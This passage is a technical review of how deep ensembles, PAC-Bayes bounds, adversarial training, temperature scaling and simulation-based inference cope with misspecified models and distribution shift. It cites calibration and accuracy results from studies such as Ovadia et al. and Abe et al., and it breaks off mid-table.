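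Suppose instead that the list contains only m = −2 and m = 2. These models are equally good, and equal weights would be perfect. The log of the ratio of their weights is four times the sum of the data, which for 100 points has a standard deviation of 89. In half of all samples, one model's weight is more than e⁶⁰ times the other's. Either model is equally likely to be the favored one, and the expected NLL is then 5.42. *Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support* (2023) describes this problem in general. The weights collapse onto one model too readily, even when several models predict about equally well, and a fresh sample from the same source can change which model gets most of the weight.

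A standard deep ensemble does no better, because the training loss has a single minimum, at the mean of the data, and every member reaches it from any starting weights. With enough data, five members all predict N(0, 1), and so does their average. Training each member on its own random resample of 100 points would spread their means by only about 0.22, which would lower the NLL only to about 3.32, even with many members.

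Two members trained jointly on the NLL of their average would move towards −2 and 2 if they started slightly apart. This amounts to fitting a two-peaked model, which a single network with two peaks in its output could also do. Some ensemble methods instead add a penalty that forces the members apart. The 2017 recipe trains its members independently and has no such penalty.

The recipe's learned variance lowers the NLL from 3.42 to 2.22, which is nearly 90% of the possible improvement, and a single network can achieve this. Even if the ensemble had members centered at −2 and 2, the recipe would merge their Gaussians into N(0, 5) and lose the two peaks.

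Unlike in this example, the loss of a real network has many good solutions, and different starting weights lead to different ones. Averaging helps to the extent that these solutions make different errors. But a restriction on every member, such as a single-peaked output, produces an error that all members share.

### What PAC-Bayes bounds reward

PAC-Bayes bounds make the role of these differences precise. Such a bound is an upper limit on the expected loss on new data, and it holds with a chosen probability. In *Learning under Model Misspecification*, Masegosa (2019) used two kinds of bound to explain why Bayesian averaging predicts poorly when the model is wrong.

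Let ρ be the weights on the models. In a deep ensemble, each of the M members has weight 1/M. Let L(θ) be a model's expected NLL on new data and L̂(θ) its average NLL on n training points. The standard, first-order bound states that with probability at least 1 − ξ,

$$\mathbb{E}_\rho[L(\theta)] \le \mathbb{E}_\rho[\hat L(\theta)] + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho, \pi) + \log\frac{1}{\xi} + \psi}{n}.$$

The first term on the right is the members' average training loss. KL(ρ, π) measures how far the weights have moved from a prior π, chosen before seeing the data. The term with ξ grows as we require the bound to hold with more certainty. ψ depends on how much training losses can differ from expected losses. Computing it requires knowing the true distribution, but it does not depend on ρ, so it does not affect which weights are best.

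The Bayesian posterior is the ρ that minimises the right-hand side. The problem is that the left-hand side averages the members' losses instead of taking the loss of their averaged prediction. Convexity guarantees that the ensemble's loss is no higher than this average, so the bound also holds for the ensemble. But the bound has no term for how much the members' predictions differ. If four members are slightly worse than the fifth, replacing them with copies of the fifth lowers the average loss. Masegosa showed that an ensemble of identical copies of the single most probable model can be an optimal solution.

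His second-order bound limits the loss of the averaged prediction directly and subtracts a term for the members' differences:

$$L(\rho) \le \mathbb{E}_\rho[\hat L(\theta)] - \hat V(\rho) + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho, \pi) + \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{1}{\xi} + \frac{1}{2}\psi'}{n}.$$

The other terms play the same roles as before. The new one averages, over the training data,

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}_\rho\big(p(y \mid x, \theta)\big)}{2 \max_\theta p(y \mid x, \theta)^2}.$$

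The numerator is the variance of the probabilities that the members give to the observed outcome, which is zero when the members are identical. The denominator normalizes this variance using the highest probability that any model in the class could give to that outcome.

In the cat-and-dog example, the two networks gave the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which have a variance of 0.16. If some model in the model class could give a probability of 1, the variance term is 0.08. Subtracting this term from the members' average NLL of 1.20 lowers the bound on this example to 1.12. The ensemble's actual NLL is 0.69.

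So the term greatly understates the benefit of averaging. The ratio of a probability to its maximum lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most 1/4, and the term, which divides that variance by 2, is at most 1/8. In the two-peak example, moving the members from 0 to −2 and 2 raises their average loss by 2. The ensemble's real loss falls by 1.37, but the bound subtracts at most 0.125 from the average loss, so minimising the bound would not find the best pair. Masegosa also derived a tighter version of the term, which can reach 0.31 for two members, but this is still too small to offset the increase of 2.

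The bound can still favour a smaller spread. Masegosa fitted five lines to data that were noisier than the model assumed. When he trained them on the tighter bound, the lines did not collapse into one, and their average had a wider spread that matched the data better. He also tested small networks with 20 hidden units on pictures of clothing and on CIFAR-10. The members started from identical weights and saw the same batches, so only the new term could separate them. These ensembles had a lower NLL than a single network, which is good evidence that the term produces useful differences, but he did not compare it with the usual method of starting from different random weights.

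Ortega, Cabañas and Masegosa (2021), in *Diversity and Generalization in Neural Network Ensembles*, extended the analysis to other losses. They showed that

$$L(\rho) \le \alpha\,\big(\mathbb{E}_\rho[L(\theta)] - \mathbb{D}(\rho)\big),$$

where D measures how much the members differ. For squared error, α is 1 and the two sides are equal, so the ensemble's loss is exactly the average loss minus the variance of the predictions. For log loss, α is also 1, and D is Masegosa's term. For the error rate of a majority vote, α is 4. That makes the bound loose, since identical members that are each wrong 10% of the time get a bound of 40%.

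For squared error and log loss, the inequality also implies that an ensemble beats a particular single model if D is larger than the members' average loss minus that model's loss. D can never exceed the members' average loss, so more accurate members can differ less.

Hauptvogel and Igel (2024) report in *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* that training on such a bound did not produce better ensembles of larger networks. With ResNet20, a 20-layer image network, Ortega and colleagues found that joint training on their bound did not make the members much more diverse, and the results were similar to or worse than those of independently trained members.

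### Equal, Bayesian and optimised weights

Hauptvogel and Igel kept the members' training independent and tested whether better voting weights would help. Their bound on the majority vote's error uses the tandem loss, the share of examples that two members both get wrong. A member that is mediocre overall can therefore receive more weight if it is right where the others are wrong. The tandem loss must be estimated on held-out data, so they optimised the weights on half of the test set, measured accuracy on the other half, and then swapped the halves.

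They tested film reviews (IMDB), small photographs in 10 or 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and scans for diabetic eye disease (EyePACS). The last column gives results for Bayesian methods from earlier papers:

| Network and data | Best single network | Equal weights | Optimised weights | Bayesian ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-LSTM, IMDB | 85.3% | 87.1% | 87.2% | 87.0% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 91.8% | 93.8% | 93.8% | 93.6% |
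| ResNet110, CIFAR-10 | 94.3% | 95.6% | 95.6% | 95.5% |
| WRN28-10, CIFAR-10 | 96.1% | 96.7% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| ResNet110, CIFAR-100 | 74.5% | 79.4% | 79.3% | 78.1% |
| WRN28-10, CIFAR-100 | 79.8% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 82.8% |
| ResNet50, EyePACS | 89.5% | 91.0% | 91.0% | 90.9% |

Averaging several networks improved every result, and the choice of weights hardly mattered. The comparison with Bayesian methods is rough because most of the Bayesian ensembles had 5 to 10 members, while the equally weighted ones had 8 to 40. Still, it shows that this accuracy did not require the more complicated methods.

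Optimising the weights also raised the accuracy that the bound guarantees, from 42.5% to 74.3% for ResNet20, still well below the measured 93.8%. Optimised weights reduced the harm from bad members too. When Hauptvogel and Igel added networks saved partway through training to the ResNet110 ensemble on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 78.0% with equal weights and 79.3% with optimised weights. Optimising a first-order bound instead put the weight on a single network, as the theory predicts.

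These tests measured accuracy on ordinary test data and did not deliberately misspecify the models, so they are evidence about how to weight members and only indirectly about misspecification. Hauptvogel and Igel concede that the collapse of Bayesian averaging may matter little in practice if a large network can come close to the truth, but they argue that the members of a Bayesian ensemble will still tend to be too similar.

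The two methods also differ less than the 2017 paper suggests. Some researchers interpret a deep ensemble as an approximation to Bayesian averaging, whose members represent different regions of the posterior. With a realistic amount of data, many different networks fit about equally well, so an exact Bayesian average would also combine different functions. Minka's argument applies fully only once there is enough data to single out one network.

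### Adversarial training and a wrong likelihood

Adversarial training addresses a different problem, which is easiest to see when it is written as distributionally robust optimisation. Ordinary training minimises the expected loss under one distribution P. Distributionally robust optimisation minimises the worst expected loss over a whole set U of distributions:

$$\min_\theta \max_{Q \in U} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta, x, y)].$$

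Let U contain every distribution that results from moving each input by at most ε per coordinate while keeping its label. An adversary can choose the worst move for each example separately, so

$$\max_{Q \in U} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta, x, y)] = \mathbb{E}_P\Big[\max_{|\delta_i| \le \epsilon} \ell(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big].$$

The right-hand side is the loss on the worst adversarial examples. If it equals 0.3, no shift in U can raise the expected loss above 0.3. Making every pixel of a photograph 1% darker is such a shift when ε is 1%. The guarantee also holds for an ensemble, because its NLL is never above its members' average.

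The guarantee is only approximate, because FGSM does not always find the worst case for a deep network. The set U can also contain distributions that could never occur. If the true label changes within a distance of ε, as it may have done on the naval propulsion data, adversarial training guards against examples with wrong labels, which reduces accuracy.

Adversarial training does not enlarge the model class. The two-peak example has no inputs to perturb, so m stays at 0. In the forked-road example, adversarial training can make the prediction more stable when the camera image changes slightly, but the prediction is still a single Gaussian whose peak lies between the lanes.

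For the straight line fitted to y = x², it makes the fit slightly worse. Moving the input by ε can change the prediction of a line with slope w by ε|w|, so the worst-case squared error is

$$(|y - wx - b| + \epsilon|w|)^2.$$

Adversarial training favours flatter lines. With ε = 0.01, the best slope falls from 1 to about 0.99, but a line still cannot match the curve. Training on shifts of 0.01 around inputs between 0 and 1 also does not prevent the line's large error at x = 2.

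Other sets U guard against other changes. For example, an adversary that can give more weight to some training examples forces the model to do better on groups where it did poorly. But the trained model still comes from the same misspecified class, so the choice of U can only change which errors it makes.

### Simulators that do not match reality

Scientists often have to use models they know are wrong. For example, an epidemiologist may want to infer an infection rate from real case counts, using a simulator that turns a rate into a series of counts. In simulation-based inference, researchers run the simulator with many parameter values and train a network on the results. Given an observation, the network outputs a posterior, a probability distribution over the parameters.

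If the simulator is wrong, real data may look unlike anything in the training set, so misspecification can also create out-of-distribution inputs. *Robust Neural Posterior Estimation and Statistical Model Criticism* (Ward, Cannon and colleagues, 2022) separates two problems. The network may approximate the simulator's posterior badly because it has to extrapolate, and even the exact posterior may be misleading because it assumes the wrong process generated the data. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (2024) demonstrates the extrapolation problem. Its networks closely matched a standard sampling method when the simulator was right but differed considerably from it when the simulator was wrong.

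*Investigating the Impact of Model Misspecification in Neural Simulation-based Inference* (Cannon, Ward and Schmon, 2022) tested whether ensembles help. In its simplest problem, the simulator draws 100 numbers from a Gaussian with unknown mean θ and standard deviation 1, and the network's only inputs are the sample's mean and standard deviation. The real data have extra noise, which at the second noise level raises their standard deviation to about 2.2, while simulated samples almost always fall between 0.8 and 1.2. The correct posterior under the simulator depends only on the sample mean, so the unusual standard deviation should not affect the network's output. But two common methods gave posteriors that did not overlap at all.

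The full benchmark used this problem and two harder ones, a model of volatile share prices and a standard test with five parameters. For each problem, the researchers distorted 50 simulated observations at four increasing strengths. They computed the exact posterior under the simulator and checked how much of it fell inside the region the network gave. A region meant to hold 90% of the probability should contain at least 90% of the exact posterior.

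As remedies, they tried a deep ensemble, which here averages the networks' posteriors, and sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights around which the loss stays low. The second method resembles adversarial training but perturbs the weights instead of the inputs. They did not test adversarial training itself.

As the distortion grew, single networks became more overconfident and varied more from one training run to the next. Averaging networks reduced these effects somewhat in most settings, but on the Gaussian problem the ensemble was sometimes less conservative than its members were on average. Sharpness-aware minimisation helped some methods and harmed others. On the share-price problem, no method was satisfactory at every level of distortion. Cannon and colleagues concluded that no remedy they tried prevented failure in all cases.

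Approximate Bayesian computation, a much older method without neural networks, often did better. It runs the simulator many times and keeps the parameters whose output comes closest to the observation. It remained cautious at every level on the Gaussian problem and was only slightly overconfident at the highest level on the five-parameter one, but it did poorly on share prices. The method does not extrapolate a learned function, and because it accepts outputs that only roughly match the observation, it in effect allows for some error in the simulator.

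### Using disagreement to detect a wrong simulator

If networks fail in different ways on strange data, their disagreement could serve as a warning. In *Simulation-based inference with deep ensembles*, Alvey, Contaldi and Pieroni (2025) tested this with five networks. Each simulated observation had ten points with the same mean θ and a noise level of 0.01. The researchers trained the networks on 10,000 values of θ and drew fresh noise each time.

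They measured disagreement by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between each pair of posteriors, which is the average log ratio of the two densities under one of them. For two Gaussians of equal width whose centres are γ standard deviations apart, it is γ²/2. After training, the largest divergence between any two networks was 0.07, which corresponds to a gap of 0.37 standard deviations between such Gaussians. They used this as the baseline, so a much larger value on real data would suggest the simulator is wrong.

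They then added a bump, which the simulator could not produce, to the middle of the ten points. Disagreement stayed near the baseline for small bumps and began to rise clearly at a height of about 0.013, slightly more than the noise in one point. At 0.03 the posteriors were visibly spread out.

The test is sensitive, but the estimate of θ can already be noticeably wrong by the time the networks start to disagree. A bump of 0.013 also raises the average of the ten points, which alone moves the estimate by roughly one to two posterior standard deviations. A classical chi-squared test, which checks whether the points scatter around a constant more than noise would explain, detected the bump at about the same size. Alvey and colleagues recommend such tests as a first check because they need less computation. In their view, the ensemble has the advantage of needing no explicit alternative model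 and working directly on the posteriors. They tried it on one artificial mismatch and did not report a false-alarm rate.

They also warn that low disagreement does not show that the answer is right, since all the networks could converge on the same wrong one. Such a case is easy to construct in the Gaussian problem of Cannon and colleagues. Suppose the networks receive only the sample mean and not the standard deviation, so the input looks normal despite the extra noise. Well-trained networks will agree because they will all give the simulator's exact posterior, whose standard deviation of 0.1 reflects the simulator's wrong noise level. At the second noise level, the sample mean varies around θ with a standard deviation of 0.22, so the networks' 95% interval contains the true value only about 62% of the time.

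Dealing with this requires changing the model. Ward and colleagues added an explicit model of the simulator's errors. It assumes that each summary of the data, such as its mean or standard deviation, either matches the simulator almost exactly or deviates from it by an amount drawn from a wide distribution, with a prior probability of one half for each. Their method infers many versions of what the summaries would have been without the error and averages the network's posteriors over them. Like an ensemble, it averages predictions, but it uses a single network and varies the observation.

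The method also estimates the probability that each summary is misspecified, so a scientist can see which part of the simulator to doubt. Ward and colleagues report that it performed well on their artificial examples, where the standard approach gave erratic and misleading posteriors. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) replaces an error model fixed in advance with a learned one. One of its tests is an epidemic in which 5% of weekend infections are not recorded until Monday, a delay that the simulator leaves out.

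## Image classifiers tested on corrupted and unfamiliar images

Deep ensembles are considered robust largely because of a 2019 benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues, which compared ensembles of ten networks with six other methods of estimating probabilities on increasingly corrupted images. The ensembles did best on most measures, and later results have mostly been similar. However, the ensembles in the benchmark were still far too confident on heavily corrupted images.

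### The benchmark

Ovadia and colleagues trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer network on ImageNet, then tested them on corrupted copies of the test images, which kept their original labels. They used 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five strengths each. To test inputs from unknown classes, they gave house numbers from SVHN to the CIFAR-10 networks and letters from NotMNIST to networks trained on MNIST digits.

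Besides ensembles, they tested a single ordinary network, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout and stochastic variational inference (SVI). SVI learns a mean and a spread for each weight, uses them to draw the weights of many networks at random, and averages those networks' predictions. Versions of dropout and SVI that need less computation because they affect only the network's last layer did no better than the single network on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

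Lakshminarayanan also co-wrote the benchmark, but its ensembles omit the adversarial training used in the 2017 method. The paper describes them as networks trained independently on the entire data set from random starting weights. Its appendix gives the training settings for each data set, and the only changes to the training photographs are random flips and crops.

### Results on corrupted images

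The paper gives accuracy only as plots, in which ensembles had the highest accuracy under shift. Its tables summarise the other scores over all 80 corrupted test sets:

| Score | Single network | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median Brier score | 0.425 | 0.392 | 0.349 | 0.299 |
| CIFAR-10, median ECE | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10, upper-quartile ECE | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.174 | 0.110 |
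| ImageNet, median Brier score | 0.733 | 0.726 | 0.754 | 0.667 |
| ImageNet, median ECE | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet, upper-quartile ECE | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.109 | 0.053 |

(Despite the paper's formula, these Brier scores must be sums over the classes. Divided by a thousand classes, a score could never exceed 0.002.)

The ensemble's advantage in calibration is clearest on the test sets where calibration was worst. On CIFAR-10, the lower-quartile ECE was 0.031 for the ensemble, 0.022 for temperature scaling and 0.021 for dropout, so the two methods that need less compute were slightly better calibrated on the easier sets.

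*Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization* (Krishnan and Tickoo, 2020) used the benchmark's published predictions to calculate scores at each corruption strength. On CIFAR-10, the single network's ECE rose from 4.6% on clean images to 9.8%, 13.9%, 18.3%, 23.6% and 31.5% at strengths 1 to 5. The table below shows the averages over the 16 corruptions at strength 5. Its last column gives the scores of a model that assigns every class the same probability.

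| Score at strength 5 | Single network | Temperature scaling | Ensemble of ten | Equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ECE | 0.315 | 0.199 | 0.161 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, Brier score | 0.785 | 0.697 | 0.639 | 0.900 |
| CIFAR-10, NLL | 2.65 | 1.85 | 1.78 | 2.30 |
| ImageNet, ECE | 0.194 | 0.160 | 0.088 | 0 |
| ImageNet, Brier score | 0.964 | 0.945 | 0.888 | 0.999 |
| ImageNet, NLL | 5.23 | 5.09 | 4.60 | 6.91 |

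On CIFAR-10, the single network's NLL was worse than that of assigning equal probability to every class. The network still recognised many of the images, but its confident mistakes raised the NLL more than its correct predictions lowered it. The ensemble did better than equal probabilities on average, but not for every corruption. For the worst quarter of corruption types, its NLL was at least 2.59 and its ECE at least 0.255, so a user who trusted its stated confidence on those images would have been badly misled.

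On ImageNet, the single network's ECE rose with every increase in corruption strength, while the ensemble's did not. This could happen if the ensemble was slightly underconfident on clean images, because a small drop in accuracy would then bring accuracy closer to confidence.

### A replication in 2026

In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 tests with a different network, ResNet-18, and only four members. They trained each member on the ordinary classification loss and ran the experiment with five random seeds.

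| Score | Single, clean | Ensemble, clean | Single, strength 5 | Ensemble, strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.941 | 0.952 | 0.558 | 0.575 |
| ECE | 0.034 | 0.007 | 0.323 | 0.206 |
| NLL | 0.237 | 0.152 | 2.545 | 1.682 |

Averaging the networks' predictions raised accuracy on corrupted images by less than two percentage points, and dropout did just as well, at 57.8%. The main improvement was in calibration. If the calibration error consisted entirely of overconfidence, which is likely at this strength of corruption, average confidence was about 88% for the single network and 78% for the ensemble. Both were right less than 58% of the time, so the ensemble's confidence was still unreliable, though clearly better than the single network's.

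The study's main subject was BatchEnsemble, a method that needs less computation and memory and whose members share most of their weights. The members were nearly identical, so averaging their predictions changed little. Its ECE at strength 5 was 0.308, close to the single network's.

### Why temperature scaling falls short

Temperature scaling divides the softmax inputs by a constant T:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

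With T = 2, the inputs 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 instead of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does too. Practitioners usually choose the T that gives the best NLL on held-out data. On ordinary test data, this typically lowers ECE from about 8–10% to less than 2%, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023).

But the right T depends on how overconfident the network is, and shift changes that. Suppose a two-class network's softmax inputs differ by 4 on every clean image, so its confidence is 98%. If its accuracy is 90%, a T of 1.82 lowers its confidence to match. On blurred images, suppose the difference falls to 3 and accuracy falls to 60%. The unscaled confidence would be 95%, and the same T would lower it only to 84%, still far above the accuracy. The correct T would be 7.4, but finding it would require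 labelled blurred images.

*Re-Examining Calibration* (2022) demonstrates the problem in question answering. Fitting the temperature on questions that the model had answered with 90% accuracy gave a low temperature, which did not transfer to questions that the same model had answered with 10% accuracy. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of satellite-image models, temperature scaling barely changed one model's ECE under heavy artificial cloud (0.403 with scaling, 0.400 without). Ensembles reduced the calibration error somewhat, but it was still large.

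An ensemble has an advantage here because its correction can grow with the shift. In tests by Zamyatin and colleagues, disagreement between members, measured by mutual information, rose from 0.037 on clean images to 0.176 at corruption strength 5. The averaged prediction therefore became more cautious without labels for the corrupted images. The correction was still too small, because members that make the same mistake don't disagree.

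Temperature scaling still gives some benefit on corrupted images. At strength 5 on CIFAR-10, it achieved 75% of the ensemble's reduction in ECE and 92% of its reduction in NLL, with almost no extra computation. On ImageNet, the shares were 32% and 23%. Ovadia and colleagues also tested a model that predicts clicks on online advertisements, simulating shift by randomly replacing some of its inputs. The single network's median Brier score was 0.385, which temperature scaling worsened to 0.391 and the ensemble improved to 0.366. However, the ensemble's median ECE, 0.100, was no better than the single network's 0.097.

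*TrustMix* (2026) presents a calibration method that uses only unshifted data but can still work on corrupted images. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet images at the highest corruption strength, its ECE was the lowest or tied for lowest among the methods compared. Its advantage in NLL was less consistent.

### How many members are enough

Ovadia and colleagues tested ensembles of up to 50 networks on increasingly blurred images and found that most of the gain came from the first five networks.

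The formula A + B/M for the expected Brier score of an ensemble of M networks, which fitted the 2017 ImageNet results, also holds for corrupted images. It explains why small ensembles achieve most of the possible improvement. The improvement over a single network is B(1 − 1/M), so five members achieve 80% of the maximum, B, ten achieve 90% and fifty achieve 98%.

Corruption can change A and B but not these percentages. If the members differ more on blurred images, B is larger and each added member helps more, but five members still achieve 80% of the possible improvement. Adding members does not reduce A, so a bigger ensemble is a poor way to reduce the overconfidence that remained at strength 5. Single networks with twice as many filters were no better on moderately or heavily corrupted images, so size alone did not explain the ensembles' advantage.

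### The exception on handwritten digits

Ovadia and colleagues rotated MNIST digits or shifted them sideways. SVI had the lowest accuracy on normal digits but by far the best Brier score once the rotation or shift was large. It was also the most uncertain about the letters in NotMNIST, while most other methods, including temperature scaling, often made confident predictions about them.

SVI was generally the least confident method. Low confidence helps whenever accuracy drops sharply, so the result may reflect SVI's low confidence overall more than an ability to recognise unfamiliar inputs. SVI's most confident predictions were also more accurate than those of the other methods. Its low overall confidence could explain this too, because fewer and easier images would then reach high confidence.

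SVI's advantage did not carry over to photographs. On CIFAR-10, its median Brier score was 0.363, against 0.299 for the ensemble, and Ovadia and colleagues could not get SVI to work well on ImageNet. They warned that the ranking of methods on MNIST does not reflect the ranking on other data. The warning also applies to the 2017 paper's evidence that adversarial training helps with unknown classes, which came from the same digits and letters.

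Krishnan and Tickoo later made SVI work on ImageNet by starting from the weights of a trained network. At corruption strength 5, its ECE was 0.119, worse than the ensemble's 0.088. Adding a training penalty for confident errors and uncertain correct predictions lowered the ECE to 0.054, with accuracy comparable to the ensemble's. The ensemble had a slightly better NLL, at 4.60 against 4.71. So good calibration under corruption does not require an ensemble, though SVI needed a special training objective to achieve it.

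### House numbers shown to CIFAR-10 networks

The evidence for ensembles is weaker on inputs from unknown classes. Ovadia and colleagues found that ensembles were quite uncertain about images of house numbers, but the temperature-scaled network was the most uncertain of the methods compared. Detecting unfamiliar images also depends on how uncertain a model is about normal ones.

Using the same published predictions, Krishnan and Tickoo obtained an AUROC of 0.965 for the single network, 0.967 with temperature scaling and 0.958 for the ensemble, so averaging ten networks made detection slightly worse. In the replication by Zamyatin and colleagues, averaging four networks raised the AUROC from 0.893 to 0.924. The two studies used different networks and different uncertainty scores (entropy in one, the highest class probability in the other), which may explain the different results. Averaging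 raises uncertainty on difficult normal images as well as on unknown ones, so it does not necessarily separate the two better.

In the replication, the ensemble did better than the single network but still made many errors. With a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images, the ensemble wrongly accepted 20% of the house numbers, compared with 32% for the single network.

Ovadia and colleagues also ran a more realistic test with bacterial DNA. Networks trained on ten classes of bacteria received a mix of sequences from those classes and 60 others. Ensembles did best, but fewer than 65% of their predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 were correct.

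### Newer networks and image segmentation

The remaining error depends heavily on the networks. *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026) tested ensembles of four networks. For convolutional networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-100, the ensemble's expected calibration error (ECE) on corrupted images rose above 16%. The paper's proposed method, which gets varied predictions from a single network, stayed at about 5–6%.

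On corrupted ImageNet images, the ECE of a single pretrained vision transformer rose from 4% to 10% as the corruption became stronger, while the ensemble's stayed at about 1–2%. The ensemble was therefore well calibrated in absolute terms, at least on average over the 15 types of corruption. The single transformer was also much better calibrated than the single networks in the CIFAR-10 tests, so there was less error for averaging the ensemble's predictions to correct.

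Results were less favourable for segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) tested ensembles on corrupted photographs of city streets. Averaging the models' predictions improved the segmentation, but whether it improved calibration depended on how the researchers combined the predictions and which calibration score they used.

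### Brain scans and sleep recordings

Shet, Liang and Zhang (2026), in *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*, trained three networks to outline brain tumours in MRI scans. On 271 ordinary held-out scans, the ensemble's outlines overlapped with the expert outlines only slightly more than a single network's did, by 0.003 to 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. The clearest gain was in calibration, where ECE for whole tumours fell from 0.069 to 0.059, but both the ensemble and the single network were overconfident.

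They then degraded the same scans with noise, blur, uneven brightness and altered contrast. Under the strongest uneven brightness, the single network's ECE rose by about 25%, from 0.077 to 0.096, but its average uncertainty rose by only about 5%. Disagreement among the three networks rose by 23% under the same uneven brightness and by 31% under the strongest blur.

Disagreement therefore responded to the damage more than the single network's confidence did. But a hospital could not use these percentages to work out how many bad scans a warning would catch, because that depends on how much disagreement varies between good scans, and Shet and colleagues did not test a threshold for raising an alarm. Disagreement also became slightly worse at locating the errors within a scan as the damage increased. On scans from the official challenge, a related ensemble of five networks often missed small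 separate tumours, and they could not check from the available results whether its uncertainty would have revealed this. Disagreement is a promising warning signal, but the study does not show that probabilities are reliable under shift.

In *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026) trained networks to label four-second windows of brain and muscle recordings from ordinary laboratory mice as wakefulness, REM sleep or non-REM sleep. They tested the networks on real distribution shifts, using recordings from mice with narcolepsy, mutant mice, rats and other laboratories. The ensembles had ten members because larger ones performed little better on validation data.

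| Network and method | Accuracy, normal data | Accuracy, shifted data | ECE, normal data | ECE, shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Sleep, single | 93.8% | 84.6% | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| U-Sleep, temperature scaling | 93.8% | 84.6% | 1.6% | 7.2% |
| U-Sleep, ensemble | 95.4% | 89.0% | 2.1% | 4.7% |
| CNN-GRU, single | 94.6% | 86.4% | 1.5% | 7.1% |
| CNN-GRU, temperature scaling | 94.6% | 86.4% | 1.5% | 7.1% |
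| CNN-GRU, ensemble | 95.1% | 88.0% | 1.4% | 6.6% |

The ensembles improved accuracy more on shifted data than on normal data. For U-Sleep, this may be partly because single networks varied a lot between training runs, and averaging protects against an unlucky run. Calibration improved clearly for U-Sleep but hardly at all for CNN-GRU. For both models, the ensemble's ECE was at least twice as high on shifted data as on normal data.

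Whether that is adequate depends on the use. If the software passes its most uncertain windows to a human expert, the relevant measure is the error rate among the windows it keeps. Averaged over all possible shares of windows kept, this rate fell from 5.4% to 2.7% for U-Sleep and from 5.5% to 3.6% for CNN-GRU, which is a substantial practical benefit. Sørensen and colleagues also tested whether uncertainty could identify windows with signal artefacts. The ensembles' AUROCs were 0.51 and 0.57, barely better than guessing.

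## A single larger network in place of an ensemble

A practitioner could use an ensemble's compute for a single larger network instead. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) found that ensembles of image classifiers had almost no advantage over a single equally accurate network, on either normal or shifted photographs. Later results on language models are more favourable to ensembles, at least when training data are scarce.

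### Splitting an ensemble's uncertainty

Abe and colleagues measured the uncertainty of a prediction with class probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ by

$$U(p) = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2,$$

which is 0 when one class has all the probability and 0.5 for an even split between two classes. For each class, the variance of the members' probabilities is the mean of their squares minus the square of their mean. Adding this up over the classes and rearranging gives

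$$U(\bar p) = V + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m U(p_m),$$

where $\bar p$ is the averaged prediction and V is the sum of the variances. The ensemble's uncertainty is therefore the members' disagreement plus their average uncertainty.

If two members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, with an average of 0.34. The averaged prediction (0.7, 0.3) has an uncertainty of 0.42. The difference of 0.08 is the disagreement between the members, which equals the sum of the variances for the two classes, 0.04 each.

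As with any squared error, the ensemble's Brier score is lower than its members' average score by exactly V. If the first class is correct, the two members score 0.02 and 0.50, which average 0.26, and the ensemble scores 0.18. The gain is again 0.08, and it would be the same if the second class were correct.

### Disagreement at equal member uncertainty

Ensemble members disagree more on shifted images than on normal ones, and many researchers thought this was why ensembles are more cautious on shifted images. But the members' own uncertainty also rises on these images. Abe and colleagues therefore compared normal and shifted images on which the members had the same average uncertainty. They tested ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, each with five members.

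Disagreement was almost the same on both kinds of image. In the main examples, it was about 1% higher on the shifted images. A few differences were larger under artificial corruption, such as for one network design under the strongest noise, but these were not consistent across designs and data sets.

This result is not mathematically necessary, because disagreement can vary while average uncertainty stays the same. Two members that predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have an average uncertainty of 0.18 and a disagreement of 0.32. If both predict (0.9, 0.1), their average uncertainty is still 0.18, but their disagreement is zero. Disagreement could therefore have exposed unfamiliar images on which every member was confident. In a small regression test, the variance of a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model, did separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Abe and colleagues fitted the model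 to 25 points between 0 and 5, and its posterior variance was much higher between −5 and 0, even at equal noise levels.

For the shifts they tested, then, measuring the members' disagreement as well as their average uncertainty did little to help identify shifted images. Most of these images still belonged to the known classes and resembled the training photographs, so the result may not hold for much stranger inputs. Averaging still improved the Brier score by V on every image.

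### Four small networks against one wide network

Abe and colleagues then looked for a single network that could match an ensemble. They compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one WideResNet-18-4, a wider network of the same depth. For shifted data, they used CIFAR-10.1, which contains newer photographs that other researchers collected using the original CIFAR-10 procedure.

| Score | Ensemble of four | One wide network |
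|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10.1 | 86.1% | 86.3% |
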